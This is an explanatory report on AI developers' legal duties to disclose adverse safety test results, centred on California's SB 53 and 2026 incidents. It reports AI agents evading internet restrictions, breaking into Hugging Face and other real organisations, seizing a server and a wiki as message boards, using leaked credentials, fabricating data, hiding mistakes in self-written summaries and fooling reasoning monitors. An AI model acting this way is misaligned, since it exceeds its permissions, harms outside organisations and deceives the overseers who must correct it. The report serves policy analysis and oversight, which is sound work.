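# When AI developers must disclose bad safety test results, and how to word their safety policies

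## What is an adverse safety test result, and to whom might a developer owe the news?

Companies that develop advanced AI models test them for dangerous abilities and misbehaviour. An adverse result is a finding, from tests the developer ran or commissioned, that a model is more dangerous, less controllable or less well safeguarded than the developer intended or claimed. No single body of law governs what the developer must then do. In the United States, its duties come partly from new state laws on AI and partly from much older rules on fraud, deceptive selling and dangerous products. The European Union has its own rules.

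### The models, the tests and the documents

Most of the new rules concern frontier models, the most powerful general-purpose systems of their time. California's SB 53, a 2025 statute reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning. This measure of computing power is only a rough guide to danger. Developers run safety evaluations, which are structured tests of three main kinds, to find out what a model can do. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), an account of a model the company was preparing for release, gives figures for all three.

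Capability tests measure what a model can do, often with its usual restrictions removed. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of exercises in turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected contamination, meaning that Astra might have seen the answers in training, so the company built a new set from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra also did well on that set, and used two previously unknown flaws in the process. Human experts also had Astra attack a hardened web browser, and it broke out of the browser and ran commands on the underlying computer.

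Safeguard tests measure whether the protections around a model work. OpenAI keeps a collection of cyber "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get a model to comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. Astra refused 91.5% of them, and an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%.

Conduct tests look for misalignment, which is behaviour that departs from what the developer or user instructed or intended. OpenAI gave its models extremely hard hacking exercises and left tempting security systems within reach, to see whether a model would attack those systems instead of doing its task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. Both models ran without the commercial product's safeguards, so these figures do not measure behaviour in everyday use.

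None of these numbers alone shows how dangerous a model is. A model may refuse every dangerous request and still be dangerous if somebody steals it or finds a new jailbreak. It may also be harmless despite refusing nothing, because it lacks the skill to do damage. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, therefore asked developers to publish results from before and after they add safeguards. They found that companies rarely did both. Meta publicly described its weapons testing for Llama 3.1 in one vague sentence that didn't make clear whether the tested version had its safeguards on. Bowen and colleagues also noted that even a full set of tests gives only a lower bound on the harm a model could do, because testers may not draw out all its capabilities.

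Many developers use a safety framework to decide in advance which results will count. This is a published document on how the company tests for severe risks and what it will do about them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a nonprofit evaluator, found twelve companies with such a document. Nine set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model needs stronger protection. Nine also covered when or how often to test, typically during training, before release and afterwards.

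Developers usually publish safety test results in a system card, the report that accompanies a model. In its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI rated three models under its own framework as High for cybersecurity and for biological and chemical risk, and below High for the ability to improve AI itself. Shorter summaries for the public, like OpenAI's for GPT-6 Astra, refer readers to the full card. SB 53 now requires a large frontier developer, one with yearly revenue above $500 million, to publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results by the time it releases a model. It can do this in a system card. It sends summaries about models in internal use to a state office in confidence.

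Adverse test results are sometimes disclosed separately from a model release, and sometimes by someone other than the developer. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions an incident that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had reported on August 4 after testing Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5.

### Four kinds of bad news

People use "bad test result" for at least four different things, and the law does not treat them alike.

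**A bad score** is a poor figure on one test, such as GPT-5.6 Sol's 56%. It may reflect the test's artificial set-up as much as the model. A score can also be worrying without crossing any threshold the developer has set. OpenAI, for example, called GPT-5.6 a meaningful step up in cybersecurity capability, but rated it below the top level because it could not carry out complete attacks on well-defended targets unaided.

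**The crossing of a danger threshold** is a judgement that a model has reached a level named in the developer's framework. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached Critical, its highest level for cybersecurity. Astra was the first model it had placed there. OpenAI based the decision on benchmarks and its experts' observations together, not on any single score. A model can cross a threshold without malfunctioning. Astra was the most capable attacker OpenAI had tested and also, by OpenAI's account, its best-behaved model. Reaching Critical changed the level of protection the framework required, which at that level applies during development as well as at release.

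**A failed safeguard** is a protection that does not work as intended. In an alignment assessment of September 2026, Anthropic tested its newer monitoring tools on records of earlier hacking incidents. One set of monitors, which reads a model's written reasoning after the fact, would have missed the worst case because it accepted the model's lengthy reasoning that its surroundings were simulated. Other layers, including a monitor that blocks actions as they happen, caught it.

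**An incident during a test** is a real-world event caused by the testing. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes an exercise in which Claude Opus 4.7 was to break into a made-up company. According to the instructions, there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The model could not reach its fictional target. It found a real company with the same name, broke in, and accessed a database holding several hundred rows of live data.

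One episode can produce several kinds of adverse result. Anthropic conceded that its pre-release testing had not indicated misalignment this severe, and it built new tests modelled on the incidents. One of these tests produced new bad scores, with Claude Mythos 5 taking a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs and two newer models doing so in roughly 30%. The distinction between kinds of result matters legally because reporting statutes mostly apply to events. According to a California Assembly analysis from September 2025, legislators narrowed some of SB 53's categories of reportable incident to incidents that actually result in harm. A bad score or a crossed threshold, however alarming, will seldom qualify.

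### Silence is lawful unless a rule says otherwise

United States law imposes no general duty on a company to publish what it knows, even when outsiders would badly want the information. The Supreme Court's *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024) illustrates this. Macquarie owned a business that stored a high-sulphur fuel oil. A coming international limit on sulphur in ships' fuel threatened the market for that oil, and Macquarie did not discuss the limit in its offering documents. When it later announced a fall in contracted storage, its share price dropped 41%.

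An investor sued under Rule 10b-5(b), part of the main federal rule against securities fraud. The Court held unanimously that this provision does not cover pure omissions, meaning silence that does not make any statement misleading. Breaching a separate disclosure regulation would not turn such silence into fraud under this provision, although the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the market regulator, could still enforce that regulation. The ruling interprets only one provision, but anyone who complains of a developer's silence must also name the specific rule that required the developer to speak. Such rules fall into three kinds.

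Some statutes require developers to report incidents. Under SB 53, a developer must tell the state about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, and must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These deadlines apply regardless of what the developer has or has not said in public.

Rules against misleading statements allow a company to say nothing, but if it speaks, it must not tell a half-truth, meaning a statement that is literally true but misleads because of what it leaves out. Securities law and consumer protection law both contain such rules, generally limited to matters that are "material", meaning important enough that a reasonable investor or consumer would weigh them. SB 53 adds a rule specifically about catastrophic risk, with an exception for statements that were reasonable and made in good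 faith. A developer that publishes a detailed account of its safeguards therefore takes on legal exposure that a silent competitor avoids, although compulsory reports narrow that difference.

Under injury law, a business has a duty to warn people about dangers in its product or conduct that it knows of or should know of. This duty can apply even when no statute requires a report and the company has made no claims. How far it extends to AI models is much less certain than the wording of a statute.

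| Audience | Main kind of rule | What triggers it |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Statutes that order a report | An event, a release or a date that the statute names |
| Investor | Rules against misleading statements, plus periodic reporting duties for listed companies | A statement that the bad result makes false or incomplete |
| Customer | Rules against misleading statements, and sometimes the duty to warn | A claim about the product, or a danger in using it |
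| Possible victim | Duty to warn | A danger that the developer knows of or should know of |

A safety researcher might choose different audiences from those in the table. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposed sending evaluation results, evidence of dangerous capabilities and near misses to governments, other developers and independent experts. The table has no separate row for other developers or independent experts. It has one for possible victims, but SB 53's 24-hour notice goes to an authority, not to the people in danger.

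A dispute over surgical gowns shows how different rules can apply to what a company tells buyers and investors about the same product. Buyers had won a judgment against the manufacturer Kimberly-Clark over gowns that failed industry tests, but the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw it out in 2020. According to the National Law Review, most of the buyers had bought gowns with no safety rating on the packaging, and the court saw no evidence that a reasonable person would find the test failures material in that case. A dissenting judge would have upheld the judgment, and the decision sets no binding precedent. An investor also sued over the gowns and lost, but on the question of who at the company had known about the problems.

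### What a company knows

Nearly all of these rules depend on what the developer knows. SB 53's reporting deadline runs from "discovering" an incident, and fraud requires a guilty state of mind. In an AI company, only a small evaluation team may know about the bad result, while an executive or a press officer speaks for the company.

*United States v. Bank of New England*, a 1987 criminal case in the First Circuit, gives the answer most favourable to prosecutors. A customer had repeatedly withdrawn more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several cheques at once, and the bank had not filed the reports that federal law required within 15 days. The trial judge told the jury that the bank's knowledge was the sum of what all its employees knew through their work. If one employee knew one part of the rule and a colleague knew another, the bank knew both. The bank objected that this made poor internal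 communication a crime. The appeals court disagreed, reasoning that large companies routinely divide up knowledge and cannot claim innocence on the grounds that no individual held all of it.

The case supports that idea less strongly than its fame suggests. Conviction also required wilfulness, and there was testimony that a head teller knew about the reporting duty and skipped a report because the man was a good customer. Later commentators disagree about how widely the collective-knowledge doctrine is accepted. The law review article *The (Guilty) Brain of the Firm* describes it as widely adopted but sparingly used, while the law firm Covington stresses in *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics* (2026) that acceptance is far from universal, particularly in civil cases.

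Adding up knowledge works worst in investors' fraud claims. In *Jackson v. Abernathy* (2020), the gown investor's case, the Second Circuit held that he could not show an intent to deceive by pointing to employees who had no connection with the company's public statements, or by arguing that senior managers would be expected to know about a key product. So if a test team knows that a monitor has failed and an uninformed executive says that it works, a statutory reporting deadline may already be running even though an investor's fraud claim fails.

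A company can still be penalised if its executives were kept uninformed. The SEC (2021) penalised First American, a property services company, after a journalist found that its software exposed over 800 million document images. The company's security staff had found the flaw months earlier and not fixed it, and the executives who issued the public statements had never been told this. The SEC charged the company with lacking proper procedures for getting such information to the people responsible for disclosure. First American paid $487,616 without admitting or denying the findings.

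AI testing adds a difficulty that the bank did not have, because much of the evidence is in machine records that nobody has read. The earliest of the three incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 dated from April. The company began its review on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar break-in. It had identified all three incidents by the next day, and on July 27 it notified the affected organisations it could reach. A fourth incident, from January, came to light only in August because the first search had missed a batch of transcripts. It is unclear whether Anthropic "knew" of the April incident at the time, because adding together what employees know does not obviously include a file that no employee has opened. But the judge in the bank case also let jurors infer knowledge from a deliberate effort not to learn, and the "should know" standard in injury law goes further.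 A developer that stores its transcripts without reading them has some control over when it discovers an incident, and a court may not let it benefit from that.

A developer can know that it is uncertain about a model's risk. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. It did not establish that Astra was at that level until about three weeks later, but it already knew that its evidence no longer supported a claim that the model was below it, and it paused internal work with Astra that did not meet its stricter security rules. Securities regulation also treats uncertainty as something a company can know, since the disclosure rule at issue in the Supreme Court's Macquarie case covers "known trends or uncertainties".

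An uncertain result limits how much the developer can safely assert. In July Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, relying on the models' written reasoning that their targets were simulated. Its account of the break-ins largely held up, but its explanation of them did not. By September Anthropic had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased, and it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims on that basis.

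## What have developers done with bad results so far?

Several AI developers published bad news about their own models in 2026, with enough dates to show when the delays occurred. Companies usually told the public within days of deciding that an incident was serious. Most of the delay came before that decision, either because nobody had read the records or because the people who had seen the problem did not think outsiders needed to know. In some cases an outsider published first.

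### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. An agent is a model that uses software tools on its own to carry out a task. OpenAI had meant to keep these agents off the internet, but they went to Hugging Face to look for the answers to ExploitGym, the very hard hacking test they were taking. California later sued OpenAI over the attack.

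The warning signs began two months earlier. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, on May 8 an agent in training tried to get around its internet restriction and failed. On May 12 another agent left a note on an internal server asking for a missing file, and other agents soon turned the server into a message board. By May 26 some agents had reached the internet. Around that time an internal OpenAI team saw the messages and the forbidden internet access, but in early July the leaders responsible for security incidents still did not know about the message board.

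OpenAI had two more chances to stop the activity. On June 27, responders traced a security tool's alert to the hacking test, but the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On July 4, the server crashed under the agents' traffic, and responders found the next day that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI closed the holes it knew of, told the maker of the server software about the flaw on July 6, and restarted its hacking tests on July 7. The agents were back on the internet a day later, and they compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and July 13.

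Hugging Face noticed the breach by OpenAI's models before OpenAI did. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, described an intrusion carried out from start to finish by an autonomous AI agent system. The company did not know whose system it was, and it had already gone to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On July 17 OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether its own data was safe. On July 19 an alert about its internal network led OpenAI to investigate. On July 20 its investigators found stolen Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and OpenAI told Hugging Face that day. OpenAI (2026) announced its involvement on July 21.

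OpenAI published one day after it connected its agents to the break-in, and eight weeks after its staff first saw agents doing things they should not have been able to do. Hugging Face had already published and was investigating, so the one-day gap is weak evidence of how fast OpenAI would have acted if nobody outside the company had noticed.

OpenAI's account also changed as its investigation continued. In early August, Fortune (2026) reported on a talk by OpenAI executives and dated the company's discovery of the agents' messages to early July. The technical report of August 26 moved the first sighting back to late May. It also disclosed that agents had used leaked Hugging Face credentials in May. The July announcement could not have covered those episodes if OpenAI had not yet found them. OpenAI has no evidence that the late-May activity was connected to the July break-in. The technical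 report still does not name one affected company, which it calls "Organization 1".

OpenAI described its failure in two slightly different ways on the same day. It wrote in the technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, and in the accompanying blog post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), that they "should have". The second wording concedes more, since it admits that staff had enough information to act.

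The blog post also says that OpenAI saw so little because it was not running its existing monitors, which read models' written reasoning, on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version of the monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. For the most severe alerts, responders must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. That rule should shorten the time between an alert and a response, but it does not determine when OpenAI tells the public about an incident.

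### The German wiki

By contrast, OpenAI did not disclose another episode from the same spring, in which its agents took over DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective used the site's edit history to rebuild deleted pages and found roughly 17,000 posts. They published their findings on September 4, and OpenAI acknowledged the omission the next day, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

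Reuters reported that OpenAI officials knew about the wiki incident and chose not to disclose it. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, citing Reuters, adds that the leadership had known for weeks while dealing with the aftermath of Hugging Face. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company's lawyers had not discouraged an investigation.

According to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*, OpenAI said it had not disclosed the wiki activity because it was not a security incident and resembled behaviour the company had already reported. The first reason has some force, because filling an abandoned website with messages is far less harmful than stealing credentials from a working company, and security teams have established routines only for such thefts. The second is weaker,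 because a repeat of known behaviour, on a real website and at this scale, shows outsiders that the problem is more common than they had thought.

OpenAI also argued that neither it nor the AI field had a clear standard for reporting misalignment. The Next Web objected that the company had signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which sets reporting deadlines of days. But those deadlines apply to serious incidents, and the wiki episode may not have been one. OpenAI's claim is easier to defend if it covers only misconduct that falls short of serious harm.

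Outsiders brought the wiki case to light, and The Business Times reports that OpenAI acknowledged some other incidents only after third parties had made them public. These included an intrusion into RubyGems, a repository of software packages.

### What Anthropic found when it looked

After OpenAI's July announcement, Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and found six in which its Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. It published the findings on July 30, a week after starting the search. The two organisations it had reached by then had not noticed the break-ins, so without the search these cases might never have become public.

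In the most troubling case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository. The package stayed up for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used the company's stolen credentials to get further into its systems.

Anthropic published quickly, but its account was incomplete. US Representative Greg Casar complained in a follow-up letter that the company had not fully answered several questions, including which models and what period the 141,006 runs covered, and whether it could now affirm that there had been no more than three incidents. There had been a fourth break-in, which turned up in August while Anthropic was collecting transcripts for METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, and found no other case as severe.

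The September assessment also made one of the original cases look worse, adding that Claude Opus 4.7, besides getting into a real company's database, had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Anthropic attributed the limits of its July analysis to its wish to publish quickly. A developer can manage this trade-off between speed and thoroughness by publishing the confirmed events first and explaining them later.

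In a separate case published on August 4, the UK AI Security Institute counted 19 unauthorised actions by Claude Mythos 5 in 10 of 122 runs, or about one run in twelve. Anthropic pointed out that the institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so a misconfigured connection could not explain this case. The institute's rate is far higher than Anthropic's six runs in 141,006, but the two are not directly comparable. Anthropic was looking for break-ins at real organisations in a large archive of tests, most of which were supposed to be offline, while the institute counted unauthorised actions by a model that was online from the start.

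On October 9, Anthropic reported further cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the company's smaller models, submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The site marked the tip as spam, so it probably did little damage. But Anthropic took about two months to detect and report it, and the police called that delay unacceptable. Anthropic considered the overall impact of the cases minimal, but it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

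Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot AI also took months to report incidents, according to The Indian Express article *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*.

### Anthropic's August Risk Report

A safeguard can also fail without any model misbehaving. On August 14 Anthropic published a Risk Report, a periodic assessment under its Responsible Scaling Policy. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes it in detail. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters that block help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where outside contractors rate and test its models. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced some 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off the blocking also turned off the logging, so Anthropic's reviewers received no record of suspicious requests.

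Anthropic later had a Claude model check every message sent during those months. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from exercises in which testers deliberately tried to get harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 randomly chosen test conversations, and found no clear misuse. This is reassuring about those months, but it depends heavily on the model having flagged the right conversations. Anthropic wrote that the discovery made it more likely that there were similar problems it did not know about.

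Because of the gap, Anthropic's first Risk Report, published in February while the filters were still off, was wrong to rate the risk from the company's models as very low. The assessment had not considered the contractor platforms. Anthropic did not raise that rating from very low to low until August, about four months after the filters went on. Correcting a published rating is more useful to readers than issuing a more accurate one without comment, because it shows them which past decisions rested on a mistake.

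Anthropic also disclosed that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain an access key and used its models for things outside their assigned work. For roughly two weeks, they could also use Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, without its biological filters. Anthropic learned of this in April from an outside tip and cut off their access within 90 minutes. It reported that nobody had taken customer data or the model itself.

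The rating that drew the most attention was for the risk of misalignment in high-stakes settings. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic had raised it from very low to low, citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low" but chose the higher rating because it had become less certain.

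### The dates together

All dates are from 2026 unless the table gives another year, and dashes mark missing dates.

| Case | Event | Developer's discovery | Notice to those affected | First publication | Who published first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | July 11–13 | First signs in late May; link to Hugging Face on July 20 | July 20 | July 16 | Hugging Face (OpenAI followed on July 21) |
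| OpenAI's agents take over a German wiki | Spring | Weeks before September 4 | – | September 4 | Outside researchers and Reuters |
| Claude breaks into three organisations | From April | July 24 | July 27 (one not reached) | July 30 | Anthropic |
| Fourth Claude break-in | January | August | By September 9 | September 9 | Anthropic |
| Claude Mythos 5 acts without authorisation in UK tests | – | – | – | August 4 | UK AI Security Institute |
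| Claude sends police a false tip | July | About September | About September | October 9 | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's filters off for contractors | May 2025 to April | – | – | August 14 | Anthropic |
| Six OpenAI misalignment cases | October 2025 to August | May 25 to August 9 (five cases) | – | September 16 | OpenAI |

Anthropic's January break-in went unnoticed for about seven months but became public within weeks of its discovery. Better monitoring would have helped uncover the break-in sooner, but it would not have made the wiki episode public, because OpenAI already knew about that.

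The disclosures also led to further discoveries. Hugging Face's post helped OpenAI identify its own agents' work, OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic's search, and preparing for an outside review turned up the fourth Claude case. A developer that publishes a bad result can therefore help others find theirs, though it does not benefit from this itself.

### How OpenAI's reporting framework works

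After the wiki episode, OpenAI promised rules for reporting unauthorised behaviour that falls short of a security breach. It published them on September 16 in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which it describes as voluntary. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* quotes the company as saying that its disclosures until then had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal". It had often waited until it had several examples to publish together, or had included them in the system card for its next model.

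The process starts with an employee. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* sets out the steps. Anyone at OpenAI may flag a possible case of misalignment. The safety and alignment teams then work out what happened, what they still do not know, whether it affected anyone outside the company and whether the public should hear about it. They put the case on one of three tracks:

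- **Ready for disclosure.** The case needs little further investigation, and OpenAI aims to publish within six business days.
- **Minor investigation.** The case needs more technical review, and the target is 12 business days.
- **Large investigation, or "slow track".** The case is complex and may require notice to third parties or a wider safety review. OpenAI set no fixed timetable.

An OpenAI employee who flags a case can ask for publication but cannot insist on it. Senior safety and alignment leaders decide whether a case needs more investigation, and technical staff decide on disclosure. A published report describes what happened, any harm and how OpenAI discovered the behaviour. The company will publish even if it has not fully fixed the problem, which removes a common reason for delay, although some unfixed problems will be risky to describe in detail.

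The open-ended track matters most because it covers the most serious cases. OpenAI said the Hugging Face incident would have gone on this track, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). A complicated break-in takes time to understand, and OpenAI needed five weeks to produce its technical report. But it published the basic facts within a day of making the connection. It could have set a short deadline for a first notice and left only the full analysis open-ended.

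OpenAI released six reports with the framework. Two concern the summaries that a model writes for itself during a long task so that it can continue after its working memory fills up. In one report, OpenAI found 27 summaries in which an unreleased research model had inserted instructions to disregard its normal constraints. Some of the inserted text said that the agent did not answer to corporations or governments. In the other, instances of GPT-5.6 Sol in training wrote summaries that hid mistakes or misbehaviour from the user.

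Two more cases arose from requests for information. While looking for a California county's earnings figures, one model found an access key exposed online and used it without permission. It still could not get the figures, so it made them up and presented them as data from the source the user had requested. Another model correctly answered a question about large lakes. When asked for a source, it uploaded its own file to the internet and cited it without telling the user what it had done.

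The last two cases resemble the events leading up to Hugging Face, on a smaller scale. In one, models used a software repository as a message board. In the other, agents working together in April put files on a public hosting site, although their task limited them to local files.

These six cases would have missed the new targets if OpenAI had counted from discovery. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* lists when the company found them. OpenAI discovered the unreleased model's summaries on August 9, more than five weeks before publication, and the GPT-5.6 Sol summaries on July 9. It found at least three others on May 25 and published them 114 days later. One upload dated from October 2025 and took nearly a year to reach the public. OpenAI had not yet adopted the targets, so these delays did not break them, but the company will have to work much faster to meet them.

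### Who chooses the cases?

OpenAI runs the tests, investigates the results and decides which ones to publish. It warned readers not to treat the six reports as evidence of how often its models misbehave. The warning is correct, so outsiders can't use the reports to tell whether the problem is growing. A company could publish six strange but harmless cases, keep a seventh to itself and still meet every deadline. This worry is not just theoretical, because only weeks before, OpenAI had kept the wiki episode from the public based on its own judgement about what counted as reportable.

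OpenAI partly accepted the objection. According to The Indian Express, it called the framework a first step and said it would develop more objective criteria with other developers, outside researchers, standards bodies and regulators. It is also working on proposals for reporting safety, security and misalignment incidents to the US government. Shared criteria would make it easier to challenge a decision not to publish, but outsiders can't challenge a decision about a case they have never heard of, so someone independent would also need to see the cases the company chose not to publish.

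Anthropic faces the same difficulty. It is setting up its own regular process, with criteria for what it will report and when. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi praised the company for including so much unwelcome detail in its August Risk Report that it did not have to disclose, provided that it was not silently leaving out the worst. Anthropic did leave out at least one important incident, which readers know because it published a review of the report by one of its own models. The model, which had access to internal messages and documents, wrote that Anthropic had fully redacted an incident that was among the most informative about model alignment, and that it could have published a less specific version. The Next Web reports that Anthropic called the model's criticisms fair.

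A developer's own model is a poor substitute for an independent reviewer, and this one took only 24 minutes. Outside reviewers have had better access to particular incidents. METR and Redwood Research, another safety research organisation, investigated the Hugging Face episode and published their own report the same day as OpenAI's technical report. METR's agreement with Anthropic lets it examine transcripts from beyond the period of the four break-ins and allows employees to share confidential information with it. Such access makes it harder for a company to omit something from its account. But both reviews began after the companies had disclosed an incident, so they do not test how the companies choose which incidents to disclose.

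## Which test results must be reported to state authorities in the United States?

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 1, 2026 (National Law Review, *U.S. AI Law*, 2026). Large developers must publish summaries of some test results when they release a model, and send other summaries to the state confidentially every three months. Developers must also report a few kinds of serious incident within days. Very few bad test results count as incidents of these kinds, so the summaries matter more than the incident reports for disclosing test results.

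### Who and what SB 53 covers

SB 53, whose text AGORA reproduces, has two tiers of developer. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, or who has started training one and intends to cross that threshold, so the duties can begin before the model is finished. A large frontier developer is one whose revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, exceeds $500 million, so a rich company can't avoid the second tier by putting its AI work into a subsidiary that earns little.

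SB 53 requires all frontier developers to report critical safety incidents and publish basic facts about each new model. Only large frontier developers must also publish a safety framework, summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and report to the state on internal use. The law's fines apply only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that hides an incident breaks the law but faces no fine under it.

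Nearly every reporting duty depends on the definition of catastrophic risk. This is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so in one of three ways:

- by giving expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
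- by carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- by evading the control of its developer or user.

Information that people can already find elsewhere in much the same form doesn't count, and neither does lawful federal government activity. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage.

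Many alarming results fall outside this definition. For example, SB 53 does not require developers to report a test showing that a chatbot encourages suicidal users, however bad the score, because the danger is to one person at a time.

### What a developer must publish at release

A frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. A smaller developer's report does not have to include test results, only items such as the release date, the supported languages, the intended uses and a way to contact the company. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk under its own framework, the results of those assessments, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took to follow the framework.

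This is the only part of SB 53 that makes test results public. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing shortly before the bill became law, explains that the bill sets no specific standards for these disclosures. A developer has to describe whether and how it assesses catastrophic risk, but it chooses the tests and the thresholds. OpenAI's conclusion on September 1, 2026, that Astra had reached its Critical level for cybersecurity came from such an assessment. It is less clear whether OpenAI must disclose a single figure, such as GPT-5.6 Sol's 56% rate of attacking tempting security systems. OpenAI could leave it out of a summary if the test was not part of an assessment under its framework, or if the summary gave a fair account of the results without it.

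The duty also depends on whether the developer "deploys" the model, which SB 53 defines as making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Giving outsiders access mainly so that they can develop or evaluate the model does not count. A developer can therefore keep a dangerous model in-house, or give it to outside testers, without publishing anything about its test results.

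SB 53 also does not require a developer to update the transparency report when it learns something worse after release. The next report is due when the developer releases a new or substantially modified model. A late discovery may make an earlier safety claim misleading, which SB 53 separately forbids, but it creates a new reporting deadline only if it is also a critical safety incident.

### What goes to the state in confidence

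Models that a company uses only internally can still be dangerous, as OpenAI's escaping agents showed. A large frontier developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. It must do so every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it gives the office in writing. These summaries are exempt from California's public records law.

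The schedule can delay reports of urgent findings. If a developer reaches one just after sending a summary, the next summary may be three months away. In early August, weeks before it placed Astra at Critical, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule that level out, and it told the public the next day. SB 53 didn't require it to disclose the finding that quickly.

The duty covers "any assessment", so a developer that never assessed the risks from using its models internally would have nothing to summarise. But it can't easily skip these assessments, because its published framework must describe how it assesses and manages those risks, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

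A less obvious gap concerns contractors, because SB 53 does not define internal use. The outside contractors who used Anthropic's models without the usual biological filters were rating and testing them. That probably was not deployment, and it is debatable whether it was internal use. If it was neither, a risk assessment of the contractors' platforms would not have to appear in either the public report or the confidential one.

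### The four kinds of critical safety incident

SB 53 requires a report of an individual event only if it fits one of four descriptions:

1. **Stolen or altered weights.** Somebody gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, or changes them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results.
2. **Catastrophic harm.** A catastrophic risk materialises and harm results.
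3. **Loss of control.** The developer or user loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. **Deception of the developer.** A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. It must do this outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

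A bad evaluation score is not a reportable incident. A developer would not have to file an incident report even if its model scored perfectly on a test of bioweapons knowledge or crossed every threshold in the developer's framework. Loss of control and theft of a model's weights count only if someone is hurt. The part of SB 53 that protects employees who report dangers uses a wider definition, which also covers weight theft that leads only to property loss.

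Deception is the only kind of incident that requires no harm, so it is the kind a test team is most likely to encounter. The exception for evaluations is sensible because testers deliberately try to elicit deception, and if developers had to report each success to the state, they could avoid trouble by testing less. But the exception also lets developers withhold early evidence from the state. A developer may know from such tests that its model will disable monitoring when given the chance, and it need not file an incident report until the model does so elsewhere.

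The exception covers only evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior". It doesn't apply if a model deceives its developer during a test of something else, such as its mathematical ability. Ordinary training isn't such an evaluation either, so the behaviour of OpenAI's unreleased research model, which wrote itself instructions to disregard its normal constraints, might be reportable. A regulator would still have to show that the model was deceiving OpenAI to get around its controls, and that the behaviour demonstrated a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The 27 odd summaries don't clearly establish either point.

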